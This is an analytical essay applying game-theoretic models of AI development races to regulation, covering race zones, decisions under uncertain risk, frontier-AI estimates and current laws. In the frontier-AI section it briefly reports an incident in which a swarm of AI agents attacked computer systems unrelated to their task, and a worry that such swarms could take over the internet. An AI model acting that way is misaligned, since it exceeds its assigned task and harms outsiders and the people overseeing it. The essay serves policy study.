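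No published experiment seems to fill this gap, but two come close. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018), people invested in research to move their firm's technology up one step at a time. Stronger competition led firms with equal technology to invest more, but it led firms that had fallen behind to invest less, particularly when the time horizon was short. This is almost the opposite of racing harder after falling behind, perhaps because catching up cost money in the experiment, whereas UNSAFE is both the faster and the cheaper move. Participants had no safety precautions to skip, so the result does not apply directly.

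*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) varied the expected length of matches between players, including language models, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no final prize. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85%, 77% and 2% of its moves, respectively. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96%, so it cooperated most when retaliation was least of a threat. Both models are old, and each tournament was run only once. Still, the contrast suggests that testing the effect of race length on one language model would be little guide to how others behave.

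A long-term race would be easy to test with people, because a small enough prize has the same effect as thousands of rounds. An experimenter could keep the nine rounds and cut the prize from 100 points to 1. By the same payoff calculation as before, players would then collectively prefer safety when the maximum risk is above about 0.49, while conditionally safe players would be risk-dominant over always-unsafe ones when it is above about 0.31. A group with a maximum risk of 0.4, between these thresholds, would be in the reversed dilemma. If those participants played UNSAFE as often as the ones in the existing experiment, the advice drawn from the model for long races would also be in doubt.

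## Deciding whether a race calls for regulation

A regulator rarely knows for certain which zone a race is in. The experiments also give it reason to doubt the model's forecast of behaviour, since people stayed careless at a risk where the model predicted that imitation would make them careful. If the regulator can see how developers behave, it should rely on that. It still needs the payoffs to judge whether the behaviour is good for the developers.

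### From estimates to advice

The procedure has four steps:

1. Define the race, then compare the prize B with W × b, the market revenue over the whole race. If B is far larger, the race is short-term. If B is far smaller, it is long-term. In between, use the full formulas.
2. For a short-term race, estimate the speed s and the disaster probability p_r. For a long-term race, estimate p_r, the detection probability p_fo and c/b, the cost of precautions relative to revenue.
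3. Find the zone. In a short-term race between two developers, multiply s by 1 − p_r. A result above 1 means the innovation zone, a result below 1/3 the compliance zone, and anything in between the dilemma zone. In a long-term race, compare p_r with the collective threshold, 1 − (1 − 2c/b)/(1 − p_fo²), and with the thresholds at which safe strategies spread.
4. Look up the advice.

The table gives the recommendations in *To Regulate or Not*.

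| Zone | Short-term race | Long-term race |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | No rule needed, though encouraging safety may help it spread sooner | No rule needed, though encouraging safety may help it spread sooner |
| Dilemma | Restrain unsafe development | Encourage risk-taking and monitor less |
| Innovation | Do not force safety; encouraging risk-taking may help it spread sooner | Do not force safety; encouraging risk-taking may help it spread sooner |

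Encouragement is useful mainly when developers are still experimenting and don't yet copy the most successful strategy reliably.

The advice for the dilemma zone of a long-term race is the least robust. Modest harm to outsiders reverses it, and the zone disappears if monitoring is weak and developers who retaliate also run a risk. The advice is also easy to misread. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, Han and colleagues wrote that risk-taking in long races "should be regulated for society's benefit", which sounds like a call to restrain it, but the original paper recommends promoting it.

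The table does not cover how to regulate. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021) covers fines and rewards, and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and colleagues, published in a journal in 2022) covers binding promises.

The Next Web's *We used game theory to determine which AI projects should be regulated* (2022), a reprint of the team's article for general readers, reduces the table to the advice that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate and that one rule for all races would fit some of them badly. Starting with the races due to end soonest is sensible for a regulator with few staff and no risk estimates, because it has the least time to act on them. But this can't replace the table, which also includes the size of the prize and the risk of disaster.

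### When the risk is uncertain

Suppose developers in a short-term race are skipping precautions, and a regulator has to decide about a rule before it knows p_r. If everyone is safe, each developer earns a fixed payoff. If everyone is unsafe, each earns s × (1 − p_r) times as much. This falls in a straight line as p_r rises, so only the mean of the regulator's estimates matters. Forcing safety raises the average payoff when:

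mean p_r > 1 − 1/s

Neither this condition nor the figures below come from the published papers.

In the standard example, with s = 1.5 and p_fo = 0.5, the condition is met when the mean is above 0.33. Suppose the regulator thinks p_r is either 0.1 or 0.7.

| True p_r | Payoff per round without a rule | Payoff per round with a rule | Wrong decision | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.9 | 51 | Regulating | About 18 |
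| 0.7 | 23.0 | 51 | Not regulating | About 28 |

If the two risk values are equally likely, their mean is 0.4. Developers then earn 45.9 on average without a rule and 51 with one, so the regulator should impose it. The regulator should do the same even if it thinks the lower risk is 60% likely, because failing to regulate when the risk is high loses more than regulating when it is low. The rule stops being worthwhile only when the chance of the higher risk falls below 39%.

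Whether an unnecessary rule or a missing one can do more harm depends on how much speed developers gain by being careless. With an unnecessary rule, developers lose at most s − 1 times a safe developer's payoff, and the loss is largest when p_r is zero. Without a needed rule, they lose at most two thirds of that payoff, and the loss is largest just below the upper boundary of the dilemma zone. A missing rule can therefore do more harm when s is 1.5, but an unnecessary rule can do more when s is above about 1.67. At s = 5, developers could lose four times what they earn by being safe because of an unnecessary rule.

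A regulator can go wrong by averaging over risks at which developers would be careful anyway. Suppose p_r has a 70% chance of being 0.1 and a 30% chance of being 0.9. The mean is 0.34, just high enough to favour a rule. But the model predicts that safety spreads without regulation at 0.9, so the rule gains nothing there and loses 18 per round at 0.1. The regulator should therefore exclude 0.9 and base the decision on 0.1. If developers stay careless at 0.9, as participants in the human experiment did, the regulator should include 0.9 in the average, which slightly favours the rule.

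Averaging s and p_r separately is also a mistake when they rise together. Skipping a few minor tests saves little time and adds little risk, while skipping nearly all of them saves a lot and adds a lot. Suppose it is equally likely that s is 1.2 and p_r is 0.1, or that s is 2 and p_r is 0.6. Using the separate averages, 1.6 and 0.35, suggests that unsafe developers earn 1.04 times as much as safe ones. Correctly calculating the ratio for each case first gives 1.08 and 0.8, which average 0.94, so a rule would help.

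Enforcement also takes resources. If inspections and paperwork reduced a safe developer's payoff by 10%, the mean p_r would have to exceed 0.40 instead of 0.33, which would cancel the whole benefit in the first example.

Research into the risk can be valuable. A regulator that knew whether the risk p_r was 0.1 or 0.7 would impose the rule only at 0.7. If the two values were equally likely, developers would then earn an average of 59.9 per round, about 9 more than under a rule that always applies. In a series of similar races, a regulator could start with the rule and lift it if the risk turned out to be low, but in a race that happens only once, it may learn the risk too late.

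### Trying the procedure on frontier AI

The first step of the procedure is difficult when the race is for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, considers AI development from a commercial, a national and a human perspective. The first two suggest races with different rivals and prizes, since companies compete for customers and countries compete for power.

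The answer to whether the race is short-term has changed since the researchers built their model. In 2021, Han and colleagues expected that AI able to do anything humans do would take very long to build, which would suggest a long-term race. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were predicting that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.

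The size of the prize matters as well as how near the finish is. Suppose the industry sells $100 billion of AI products a year and the finish is two years away. The prize then has to be far above $200 billion, and it should be at least 20 times that, or $4 trillion, for the simplified formulas to be accurate. The prize includes only what the winner gets and the runner-up doesn't, so it could be much smaller than the total value of the technology if several companies end up selling similar models.

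The next step requires a value for s, and companies have begun to publish evidence that precautions slow them down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for the models the company planned to release next. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and wrote that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. In September, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman thought the shift towards safety would be worth its cost. Two weeks later, OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

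None of this gives a value for s, which depends on how long the work would have taken without the precautions. The next table shows how much that time matters for a model that takes 26 weeks to develop safely. The figures are illustrative and assume two developers and payoffs counted per round.

| Weeks spent on precautions | s | Developers collectively prefer safety above | Imitation selects safety above |
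|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 1.30 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| 13 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The third column is simply the share of development time that the precautions take.

Even the two-week pause is hard to classify. It followed an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in which, by Amodei's account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. If the pause was a precaution, a careless rival would have avoided the two-week delay, which raises s. But if the pause resulted from earlier carelessness, then carelessness causes delays too, which lowers s. It was probably some of both, since OpenAI also attributes the pause to early evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

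Monitoring is a little easier to quantify. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself. This is mainly a cost c, which hardly matters in a short-term race. But if computing power were the only limit on progress and all of it went to monitored work, the same work would take 1.2 times as long, so monitoring alone would raise s to 1.2. The true effect is probably smaller.

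The value of s also depends on what a rule would require. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that companies test a new model for a fixed period before using it for their own work, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, so a 90-day wait need not delay the next model by 90 days. A regulator should therefore estimate s for the rule it is considering.

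There is even less evidence for estimating p_r. The Hugging Face incident did little economic damage and did not ruin OpenAI, so it was not a disaster in the model's sense. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His figure is an estimate of harm to outsiders, which lowers the threshold for a rule, whereas p_r is the chance that a careless developer loses everything.

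In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also objects to treating AI risk as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change that chance. The model partly allows for this, since a developer who plays SAFE more often runs less risk. But p_r stays fixed during a race, while in reality safety research could lower it and more capable systems could raise it, so an estimate from one year may be useless the next.

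In 2021, Han and colleagues noted that even a regulator who knows a race's time-scale still has to estimate the risk and the gain from speed, and that the data for this are usually missing at an early stage. This is another instance of the Collingridge dilemma. No published work seems to have calibrated the model for frontier AI.

It is also unclear whether unsafe behaviour prevails. OpenAI paused its training, and Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access without waiting for its rivals. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or a large part of its lead. These are the companies' own accounts, but they describe developers who sometimes play SAFE even when doing so sets them back.

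A developer's care over safety may depend on what its rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. This resembles the conditionally safe strategy, which does not stop careless developers from taking over in a short-term race. Amodei argues that coordination would let developers spend time on safety work without losing their commercial advantage. If he is right, each company is holding back less than it would like because its rivals might not hold back, as one would expect in the dilemma zone.

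The missing value of s may matter less than it seems. Counting payoffs per race suits a one-off race like this one, and the dilemma zone for two developers then runs from a risk of about zero to 0.67, whatever s is. A rule would benefit developers over a wide range of risks if the race is short-term and the winner takes nearly everything. If the runner-up got 20% of the prize, the upper boundary would fall to 0.46, and if it got half, there would be no dilemma. For frontier AI, a regulator would probably learn more from studying how the prize will be divided than from measuring s precisely.

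This calculation leaves out patients and other users who would have to wait. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he still favours slowing down. If he is right about the cures, many people could die because of a year's delay, and a regulator would have to weigh those deaths against the deaths a disaster might cause.

### What current laws go by

The researchers presented their work as a response to a difficulty raised in the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. According to The Next Web, the White Paper acknowledged that it is hard for regulators to know which races will end with unethical AI and which with beneficial AI. The team proposed going by each race's expected length.

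The main laws since then use other criteria. The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts many AI systems by how risky their use is, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, from 2025, covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to large frontier developers and uses the same revenue threshold. OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its plan for complying with such laws depends on "specific legal compute thresholds", whereas its Preparedness Framework does not.

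Computing power is at best an indirect guide to the quantities in the model. A developer that carries out a very large training run is probably close to the front, and its failures could probably do a lot of harm. The size of the run does not show how much time the developer would save by skipping precautions, or how near the prize is. But developers can at least count the operations in a training run. Nobody can measure B/W, so a law that applied only to "short-term races" would lead to disputes about which races qualify.

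The revenue thresholds, which exempt small firms from the heaviest duties, fit the model less well. Developers with large sales have income while they work towards the prize, which makes a race more long-term. A start-up with no sales depends entirely on the prize, so it has the strongest reason to skip safety precautions. There are still good reasons to exempt small firms, since Han and colleagues warn that heavy regulation favours a few big companies. But in a short-term race, a single exempt developer may beat all the careful ones to the prize.

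Some recent proposals are closer to the researchers' advice because they address timing directly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Amodei's outline for a law includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *To Regulate or Not* supports this general idea, concluding that controlling development speed appears essential in short-term races that fall in the dilemma zone.

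A regulator could discourage carelessness with a speed limit that holds every developer to the speed of a safe one. Careless developers would no longer finish first, so they would have to share the prize. In the standard example without detection, a safe developer would earn 51 per round and an unsafe one 52 × (1 − p_r), whatever the rival did. Safe developers would therefore earn more whenever p_r was above about 0.02, even if nobody inspected the precautions. (This calculation is not in the published papers.) In the innovation zone, a speed limit would lower developers' payoffs as much as a rule that forces safety, because everyone would move at the slower speed.

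A speed limit fails if it applies to only some of the racers. A developer that has to slow down while a foreign rival does not is like an always-safe developer with an always-unsafe rival, and gets none of the prize. Lifland and colleagues reply that a limit in the United States would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. That would help only if Chinese companies depended on American progress too heavily to overtake the leaders once the leaders slowed down.
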